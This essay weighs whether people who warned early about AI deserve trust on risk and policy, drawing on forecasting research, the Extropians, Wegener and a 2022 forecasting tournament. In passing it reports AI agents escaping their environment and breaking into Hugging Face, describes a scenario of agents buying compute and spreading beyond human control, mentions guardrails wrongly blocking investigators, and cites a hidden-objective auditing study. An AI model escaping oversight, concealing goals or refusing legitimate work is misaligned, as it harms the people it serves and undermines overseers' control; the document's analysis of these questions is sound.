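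Someone who has raised many false alarms may still be worth listening to. If missing a disaster is a hundred times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, an alarm that is right one time in 20 is useful. But that is no reason to adopt the person's probabilities, which may be much too high.

### Insightful, ordinary and rash people

The two-type calculation needs a third type, rash people, who often make the early call because they accept most exciting claims about the future. In another invented example, 1,000 people include 100 who are insightful, 850 who are ordinary and 50 who are rash. Among the insightful, 20% make the early call, compared with 2% of the ordinary and 50% of the rash.

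| Type | People | Make the early call | Share of early callers | Share of those who also make a second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 100 | 20 | 32% | 24% |
| Ordinary | 850 | 17 | 27% | 2% |
| Rash | 50 | 25 | 40% | 74% |

Only 5% of people are rash, but they make up about 40% of the early callers, more than any other group. An early call is still some evidence of insight, since it raises the chance that a person is insightful from 10% to 32%.

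The last column assumes that a second bold prediction also comes true, and that each type of person makes it at the same rate as the first. A second correct prediction was strong evidence of insight when there were only two types, but here it lowers the chance that the person is insightful, because rash people are much more likely to make two bold predictions. This may explain why the analyst with six correct extreme predictions had the worst record of all.

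Including rash people makes early callers less reliable. If insightful people are still right 80% of the time and ordinary people 55%, but rash people only 45%, early callers will be right 59% of the time, down from 68% in the two-type example. Someone picked at random will be right 57% of the time. If rash people are right only 30% of the time, early callers do worse than the average person, at 53% against 56%.

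Rash people are easier to detect than lucky ones because they make many other predictions that fail. Suppose you know what an early caller thought about five other bold claims, all of which turned out to be false. Rash people accept each claim half the time, and everybody else does so 2% of the time. If the caller accepted none of the five, the chance that they are rash drops from 40% to 2%, and the chance that they are insightful rises to 53%. The chance that they are rash is 53% if they accepted one and 98% if they accepted two.

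A person's other judgments can be hard to score in practice. Someone who expected both molecular machines and brain scanning to arrive soon may have made one mistake about the speed of technology, so the two errors shouldn't count separately. A check of Yudkowsky's record should include both his failed nanotechnology forecast and the fashionable ideas he rejected. Even insightful people will have made some embarrassing judgments, particularly if they published a lot when they were young. Still, the check adds evidence beyond the original success, and this evidence is available for anyone who wrote as much as the best-known early movers.

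### When success feeds on itself

Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the top performers in a field may not be the most able people in it. Early success often brings money, attention and better opportunities, which bring more success. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) summarizes the reasoning: this feedback magnifies chance events, and an exceptional result suggests that the feedback was strong, so the result is an unreliable sign of ability.

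For example, suppose that in one field people's results match their ability, and the best person scores 80. In a second field, people who get a lucky start score 100 and everyone else scores 20, whatever their ability. Everyone who scores 100 then comes from the second field, and their ability is ordinary on average, so the person who scored 80 is a better choice than any of them.

Individual early movers probably owe some of their prominence to a feedback loop. A person who becomes known for an idea attracts readers, donors and collaborators, publishes more, and has more of their old writing quoted when events seem to confirm it. Someone who made an equally good argument in 2003 and then left the field gets no credit. So the most famous early mover doesn't necessarily have the best judgment, even if early movers as a group have better judgment than most people.

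Denrell and colleagues find traces of the effect in two sets of data. Canadian hockey players who reached the National Hockey League after the country's Junior League had initially passed them over scored more points and earned higher salaries than those the Junior League had chosen. In an experiment on music downloads, among songs that reached the same final market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular, since reaching that share without early popularity took higher quality.

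If this carries over to AI, then of two equally prominent people, the one who had less support from the early circle may have shown more ability. But Denrell and colleagues' result holds only if early failure hurts weak people proportionally more than strong ones. If it hurts strong people proportionally more, a person who succeeded twice is the better choice, as most people would expect.

### The bold calls that people forgot

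Matthews mentioned the Extropians as a case of similar speculation going badly wrong. Their forecasts are also close to the list that Tichy's method requires, and some people belonged to both circles. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler among the prominent members. He went through the archive of the group's online forum and was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996.

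AI was only one of the Extropians' enthusiasms. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described them as wanting to push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible, including the internet, body modification, the merging of humans with computers, nanotechnology, genetic modification and cryogenics. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, reported that they wanted to be immortal, and recorded a conversation with a member about the body he would like to live in after uploading his mind to a computer. In the same year, seven members, including Drexler, gave their best estimates of when people would have indefinite lifespans and when there would be self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids, neither of which exists 31 years later.

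The Extropians' record is mixed. They were right that the internet and AI would change the world, and Tabarrok considers three members, Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, the most likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. A pure crank would probably have done worse. Still, someone who trusted the group on everything in 1995 would have been right about some very important things and wrong about others that seemed just as plausible to its members, and could have told them apart only by examining each argument.

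They also disagreed about AI. *An extropian festival*, in the online magazine Mindplex, covers a recent debate among former members. Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major threat to human existence, while other participants stressed the danger of not building it. All of them had taken powerful AI seriously decades before most people did, so trusting the early group doesn't settle their disagreement.

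The Extropians were not the only people to make early predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that even the experts contradicted one another. When predicted dates vary that widely, someone will be close to right whatever happens.

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a futurist whose reputation depends on which predictions people remember. Norvig defers to him on the grounds that so many of his predictions came true. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, tried to avoid choosing only successful forecasters by grading the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and scored Kurzweil's predictions as 7% accurate. The futurists who did better tended to have studied their subject in detail. Grading involves a lot of judgment, though. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which checks his predictions for 2009, notes that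 some about software came true late, and a strict grader will mark these wrong while a generous one may not.

Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, has questioned whether prominent futurists' record is as bad as people assume. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online comment by someone who had tracked down many old technology predictions, suggests that both views could be partly right. According to the comment, respectable opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible, and futurists have done far better on that question. But futurists have often expected things too soon and have shown little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences. These are one reader's impressions, not a systematic survey. If they are correct, futurists have often had the kind of success that the early movers had with AI.

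### Who stayed, who left and who joined later

Archives also show how few of their contributors are remembered. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes some 130,000 messages searchable and repeats Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members. Eleven is a lot for one mailing list, which suggests that it attracted able people, although some of them, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were already famous. The other contributors also had views about the future, but hardly anyone has gone back to check how accurate those views were.

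Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from looking only at those who succeeded or stayed, such as forecasters who turned out to be right. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) uses a diagram of an imaginary population to show how a person who sees only the successes can draw the wrong conclusion about a trait, because the failures may have had it too. For example, everyone who was famously right about AI in 2005 was bold, but so were the people who expected to be living in space by now.

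Members of the early AI circle have also had about 20 years to leave it, and who left affects how reliable the remaining members are likely to be. AI made little visible progress towards human abilities for much of the 2000s. Some careful people may have taken this as evidence against the idea and left, while stubborn people stayed. In the three-type example, if half of the insightful and ordinary callers left but only a fifth of the rash ones did, 52% of those remaining would be rash and 26% insightful. Rash people could instead have been more likely to leave, perhaps for a newer and more exciting idea. If half of the rash and ordinary callers left but only a fifth of the insightful ones did, insightful people would be the largest group, at 43%.

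Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show with a simple model that the average skill of people who survive repeated selection can rise at first and later fall, even if skilled people take as many risks as others. Lasting twenty years in the field is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment than it sounds.

Yudkowsky was an AI enthusiast before he was a critic, and used to argue on the Extropians' mailing list that self-improving AI could lead to an explosion of progress. Anyone who credits him with being early about the danger should also count this earlier enthusiasm as a bold prediction that he now rejects. To his credit, he abandoned it long before most people had any opinion on the subject. The host of the podcast Turing Church moved in the other direction. In *A conversation with Max More*, he writes that he was on the same list in the late 1990s and found its members' timelines unrealistically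 optimistic, but that the recent boom in AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid progress. He was an early member of the group but didn't share its boldest prediction, so membership alone is a poor test of who was early.

Other people count as early movers only in hindsight. A researcher who remarked in 2008 that AI might one day be dangerous, then worked on something else for ten years, can now quote that remark. People forget similar remarks about other technologies. Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people generally call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, even when the behavior was essentially the same.

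The Extropians mailing list is now searchable, so a better test is possible. Someone could pick contributors from 1996 at random, list every technology each of them expected and by when, and grade those predictions without first checking who had been right about AI. They could then compare the contributors who took AI seriously with those who didn't.

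## What were the early people right about, and what did that leave unsolved?

People who say the early movers were right about AI usually have several claims in mind, including some that have come true and others that nobody can check yet. The table lists seven of them separately. To "align" an AI is to get it to do what its makers or users intend, and a "superintelligence" is a machine far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

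| Claim | Status at the end of 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI would become very capable | Settled | Machines do skilled work that none could do in 2015 |
| It would do so within decades | Settled, except for superintelligence | Progress came in time, but superintelligence does not exist yet |
| It would transform society | Partly borne out | Spending and politics have changed, but economic growth has not exploded |
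| It would be hard to align | Partly borne out | Safety methods often work but sometimes fail badly |
| The danger would come by a particular route | Open | Several routes remain possible |
| Catastrophe is likely | Open | None has happened, and informed people disagree about the odds |
| A given remedy would work | Open | Nobody has tried one at full scale |

Some of the early people got the timing wrong. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. None exists yet, although Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that he expects one in about two to three years.

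Whether AI has transformed society depends on what counts as a transformation. Matthews reports that companies are on track to spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which would have sounded absurd in 2015. Some people expect AI to bring growth of 30% a year, but that is still a forecast.

The evidence on alignment became more worrying in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its work on new models. The pause in training lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

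Safety measures can also block the wrong people. henryaj quotes Hugging Face's account of investigating an attack by AI agents. The company first asked commercial AI models to analyze the attackers' code, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company ended up running a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead.

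These failures support the claim that alignment is hard, at least in the sense that rich companies with every reason to get it right haven't done so reliably. They give much less support to the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly turn against people. Irving thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling a superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

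How AI might cause a disaster is still uncertain. In the classic story, a machine improves itself very quickly, becomes far smarter than everyone else and takes over in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about something more gradual. According to Axios, he imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, until they resemble companies or even societies outside human control. A safeguard against a sudden takeover might do little to prevent this, so it matters whether people who warned early were right about how a disaster would happen as well as about the danger.

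The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one won't happen, because the early warnings were mostly about machines more capable than today's. Several years of living safely alongside a superintelligence would be much better evidence.

### When success on one claim supports another

Suppose that in 2015 you thought there was a 30% chance that AI would become very powerful within your lifetime, and a 40% chance that people would lose control of it if it did. You would have put the chance of both at 12%. Once AI has become very powerful, the chance of losing control rises from 12% to 40%.

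So the success of the first prediction makes the feared outcome more than three times as likely. But you would have made the same revision even if you had never heard of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because it comes from the arrival of the technology. The 40% hasn't changed, and to raise it you need evidence about whether people can control powerful AI, or a reason to trust the early movers' opinion on that question.

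According to Barnes, a successful prediction supports only the beliefs behind it and other claims that depend on them. The case for danger in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on two ideas: that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People could predict that AI would become powerful without either idea, as Kurzweil did, so AI's progress leaves both about as plausible as they were before.

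The behavior of AI agents is more relevant. Suppose OpenAI's agents broke out because doing so helped them finish a task. Someone who predicted this because they expected machines to ignore any limit that isn't part of their goal would deserve more trust about what stronger machines will do, since both predictions rely on the same reasoning. That person would deserve much less trust if the agents got out through an ordinary software fault unrelated to their goals.

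If a person holds two claims for unrelated reasons, only their general judgment connects the claims, and one correct call shows little about that judgment.

### Noticing a problem and solving it

You can notice a problem by finding a single flaw in what everyone else assumes, but to solve it you have to find something that works, and most things don't. Noticing AI risk took patience with abstract arguments about machines that did not exist. Solving it will take engineering that holds up in real systems, and a slowdown would also take agreements between companies and governments that have reasons to cheat. A philosopher who is excellent at abstract argument may not know how to negotiate a treaty.

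People also get better feedback on some of these questions than on others. Anyone forecasting AI's abilities can check their ideas against each new model and adjust. Someone with a plan for controlling superintelligence can test it only on weaker machines. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence, so a method that works today could fail then. Learning from a pause or a treaty is harder still, because nobody can see what would have happened without it.

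The ability to spot a danger overlaps with the ability to address it. Someone who understands why something is dangerous often has a better idea of where to intervene, and someone who notices it early has longer to work on it. But some people in the past were right that something was happening and wrong about its cause.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had been reading geology seriously for only about four months when he proposed in January 1912 that the continents move. Geologists at the time firmly believed that continents and oceans were permanent. The US Geological Survey's *Historical perspective* describes his evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa seemed to fit together, and the two continents had fossils of the same species, most of which could not have crossed an ocean. Antarctica had coal made from tropical plants, and glaciers had left deposits in dry parts of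 Africa. All of this made sense if the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart.

Wegener did much worse at explaining what moved the continents. He suggested forces produced by the Earth's rotation and the tides, but other scientists calculated that these were far too weak. According to a CUNY textbook, one of them worked out that forces strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth turning in less than a year. Wegener also pictured the continents plowing through the ocean floor like icebreakers. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that such a mass of rock would break up, and USGS says he was correct. Wegener also thought the continents moved about 250 centimeters a year, roughly a hundred times too fast, partly because he thought they had separated much more recently than they did.

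He had come close to a better answer in 1912, when he suggested that the floor of the Atlantic keeps tearing open along its central ridge and that hot material rises to fill the gap. This resembles the modern account of how new ocean floor forms, but he dropped the idea in his later work. Being right that continents move didn't help him see which of his own explanations was the most promising.

Other people supplied most of what was missing. Around 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes argued that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents. Surveys of the ocean floor later found magnetic stripes consistent with new floor forming and spreading outward, and most geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s. Decades later, the USGS still listed the forces behind the movement among the main unanswered questions.

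Wegener knew that he hadn't solved the problem. "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared," he wrote in 1929, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Alfred L. Wegener Quotes*. Earthguide's *Drifting Continents* notes that he never claimed to have found the mechanism. An early advocate who says plainly which part of a problem is unsolved is easier to trust on the rest.

Someone who trusted either Wegener or Jeffreys on everything in 1929 would have been partly wrong. Wegener was right that the continents moved, but he was wrong about how fast and what forces moved them. Jeffreys was right about the forces but rejected the movement itself. A single case can't show how often this happens, and plenty of pioneers have solved the problems they discovered. Geologists could also wait forty years for a better explanation, whereas people who fear AI think they have much less time.

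### What the people at the 2015 conference did next

People who worried early about AI and attended the same conference as Matthews acted on that worry in different ways. Chris Olah, whom Matthews met there, was working on AI at Google and later cofounded Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful models in the world. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Elon Musk, who spoke on the main panel, backed the founding of OpenAI later that year. He afterwards started another AI company, xAI.

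Nate Soares, also on the panel, came to the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky call for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Some early movers have both called for limits on AI development and worked to build it. In March 2023 Musk and Stuart Russell, another panelist, signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

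Nick Bostrom, the best-known writer on the panel, now argues against a ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he says building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, which Russell and others have compared it to. His reason is that everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine improves enormously.

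His simplest model compares life expectancies. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That works out at about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

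(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch of a superintelligence. Each year of safety research makes the launch less dangerous, but people die during the delay. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is no more than a few years, and it is much longer only if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases he recommends moving quickly until a superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

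All of this counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, though he notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. His argument about people alive now is consistent with his older one about the vast number of future lives at stake, because the two address different questions. But even a perfect forecaster couldn't settle the dispute between Bostrom and Soares, because the right policy depends partly on how much the interests of future people should count.

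The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who also fears that AI could kill everyone, admires some things about both Bostrom and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But he says recent papers by each of them argue for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Other proposals fall between a ban and a rush. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making the companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now, Fortune (2026) reports. Senator Bernie Sanders asked for an immediate slowdown in a letter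 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He reminded OpenAI and Meta that they had promised to stop development if AI reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards, and said this had now happened. The Trump administration rejects a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one.

Soares, Bostrom and Olah all took powerful AI seriously by 2015, but following Soares would mean banning it, following Bostrom would mean hurrying towards it, and following Olah would mean building it. An outsider therefore can't choose among these plans by trusting whoever was early, and has to compare their arguments or find evidence about their judgment on policy in particular.

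### The dispute over whether early concern helped

Such evidence might come from what happened when the early movers put their ideas into practice, which readers argued about under Matthews's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

One skeptical reader granted that the AI safety movement had been right about where AI was going, but doubted that it had made anyone safer. The reader couldn't name a breakthrough by Yudkowsky's institute in about 25 years, or by Redwood Research, the safety organization Shlegeris founded, in five. The reader thought companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a black box. In Australia, where campaigners had pressed for a government AI safety institute, official statements seemed to focus more on fake pornography and lost jobs than on human extinction. The reader suspected that little would be different if the movement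 had stuck to malaria nets and farm animals.

Another reader thought a stronger criticism was that the early movers might have made the race to build powerful AI start sooner and go faster. The reader hadn't studied the history closely enough to endorse this criticism.

Some evidence supports this. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, Shane Legg took his cofounder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for believers in superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who became an investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic also received early investment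 from the AI safety movement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The early movers also contributed ideas. henryaj points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Amodei and Paul Christiano, another early effective altruist, helped invent as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method turned programs that only continued text into useful assistants, which made them far more valuable commercially.

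A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how predictably language models improve as developers make them bigger. Investors could then see what they would get for their money, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei pushed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single language model, although many OpenAI researchers doubted this would work.

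henryaj compares all this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and pressed the United States to build a bomb only when Germany seemed to be working on one. henryaj thinks the AI safety movement skipped the quiet stage. When it began building large language models, it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on them.

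It's hard to say how much difference this made. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google had enormous computing power, so somebody would probably have built very large language models eventually. But if many researchers at OpenAI itself were doubtful, it might have taken others a few years longer. People in the field take the charge seriously too. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), one of the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes was that it had supported the leading AI companies and so contributed to a race. Other common answers were that it was too insular and had too little independent thought, although interviewees reached no consensus.

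The race between AI companies now makes it harder for any of them to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree they may soon need to slow down. Each company would rather that everyone slowed down, but none can risk doing so alone for fear that its rivals would overtake it.

Defenders of the early movers point to the field they built. The Future of Life Institute now plans to spend $100,000 a month just on online content about AI safety, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Over a year, that would exceed the entire 2015 budget of either Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's. A defender on the forum listed government safety institutes with more and better staff, independent groups such as METR that test AI models, and programs that train new safety researchers. Many of the people who built these took lower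 pay or less glamorous jobs to do it. The defender argued that doing the work sooner was valuable even if somebody else would have done it later.

Defenders also point to research. Redwood pioneered "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against you. Defenders say that tools for looking inside models have begun to detect bad intentions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The skeptical reader found this artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

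Another reader objected that institutes, testers and training programs are only means to an end, so listing them doesn't show that AI is safer. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the early movers' remedies haven't been tested on AI that could cause a disaster.

Defenders can also point to a benefit that has little to do with AI risk. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One reader estimated the pledge at roughly $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever spent. The money could do a lot of good for poor people and animals, but it depends on the success of a company that critics blame for speeding up the AI race.

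Even if the early movers sped AI up, people will disagree about whether that was a mistake. In Soares's view, any speedup brought a deadly machine closer. In Bostrom's model, an earlier superintelligence might save many people who would otherwise die before it arrived, provided the haste didn't make it much more dangerous.

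## Does good judgment in one field carry over to another?

Trusting the early movers on how likely a catastrophe is, or how to prevent one, assumes that whatever helped them foresee AI also helps with those questions. Psychologists call it "transfer" when skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Nobody seems to have studied how well people who foresaw one new technology judged other matters, but decades of research on experts and forecasters give some idea of what to expect.

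People usually expect ability in one area to carry over to another more than it does. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. Most people guess that her grades are about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only loosely related to later grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average.

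How well good judgment carries over from one field to another depends on the correlation between the two skills. If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 2% on one kind of question average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. On a second kind of question, they should average 2.4 × r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A typical member of this group would then beat about 97% of people on the second kind of question if r is 0.8, 89% if r is 0.5, and 69% if r is 0.2. Nobody knows the correlation between skill at foreseeing AI and skill at choosing AI policy.

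### Experts, newspaper readers and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of political forecasting. He spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-range forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the difficulty of the task than to the experts. For example, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, but nobody could say how.

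Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. He found that the foxes forecast better. Someone who has spent twenty years on the idea that machine intelligence will decide humanity's future looks a lot like a hedgehog, though that idea may still be right.

The later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year contest in predicting geopolitical and economic events. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers and won easily, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). They picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and had them work in teams.

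Superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions, according to a 2015 study by Mellers and others cited in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). That is good evidence of a stable skill, since forecasters who had only been lucky would have fallen back to the average the next year. It is also good evidence of some transfer, because the questions covered many countries and subjects. *Asking Better Questions* attributes their success less to expertise than to habits of mind, such as treating beliefs as hypotheses and dropping them when the facts change.

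But the questions all had the same form. Experts write tournament questions to be unambiguous and measurable, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real problems are much messier. A person might be very good at estimating the chance that a government falls by June but have no special talent for deciding how to regulate a new technology, where much of the work is finding out what to ask.

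It is also easy to exaggerate how much superforecasters outperform specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds it unclear, largely for lack of data, whether they have any advantage in a well-defined field. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says only that the tournaments showed that ordinary people could match experts, or perhaps beat them, in some domains (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

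### Where experience produces good judgment

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly intuition can fail, while Klein spent his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often succeed. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but found that they mostly agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

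Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet them, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein group long-range political forecasting with stock picking, as fields where outcomes are nearly unpredictable. Tournament questions, which typically closed within months, were evidently easier. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise is real but appears only under conditions that can be specified.

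Even within one job, people can be expert at some tasks and poor at others. Auditors who are good with hard data, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. It is hard for other people to spot, and often for the professionals themselves. They get plenty of feedback on short-range tasks, which makes them confident, and they carry that confidence over to long-range tasks where they have learned little.

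By this standard, it is reasonable to think that someone could be good at forecasting next year's AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the gains from making models bigger have been quite regular, and that trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right.

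Long-range AI questions meet both conditions much less well. Sarma and colleagues, writing about when human-level AI will arrive, say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. That question might at least have an answer soon. Nobody has any practice with machines taking over or with most of the proposed remedies.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. The early movers' forecast that AI would become powerful may have a little of this problem. If their warnings helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI, they helped make the forecast come true, and its success is weaker evidence that they understood the world they were predicting.

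Kahneman and Klein's work applies only partly here, because it concerns intuition, the kind of judgment that comes to mind without explicit reasoning, whereas people like Bostrom published arguments. Readers can check an argument step by step without knowing how much practice its author has had. But an argument about superintelligence has premises such as "a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off", and deciding how plausible those are takes the sort of judgment that nobody has been able to train.

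### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's current organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, has tested generalists and specialists on the same questions about AI. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions, ranging from the near future to the end of the century. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

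By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

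AI progress surprised every group of forecasters, and it surprised the superforecasters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four outcomes that occurred. Three were language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

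| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the four outcomes are. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A single surprise at the average figures gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on AI, but not a strong one.

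The experts' tendency to expect fast progress also made their forecasts of green technology less accurate. Both they and the superforecasters expected it to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The climate specialists and the AI specialists were different people, but both expected more of the technology they knew best. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore reflect enthusiasm that happened to produce correct forecasts, as it did for Denrell and Fang's overreacting forecasters.

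Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The individual results fit older research. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in the rest. Rules have an advantage when cues are weak because they apply the cues the same way every time.

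### Short-run accuracy and long-run fear

The tournament's designers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. The two groups were far apart on the long run, with the experts putting the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and the superforecasters putting it at 1%. But people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

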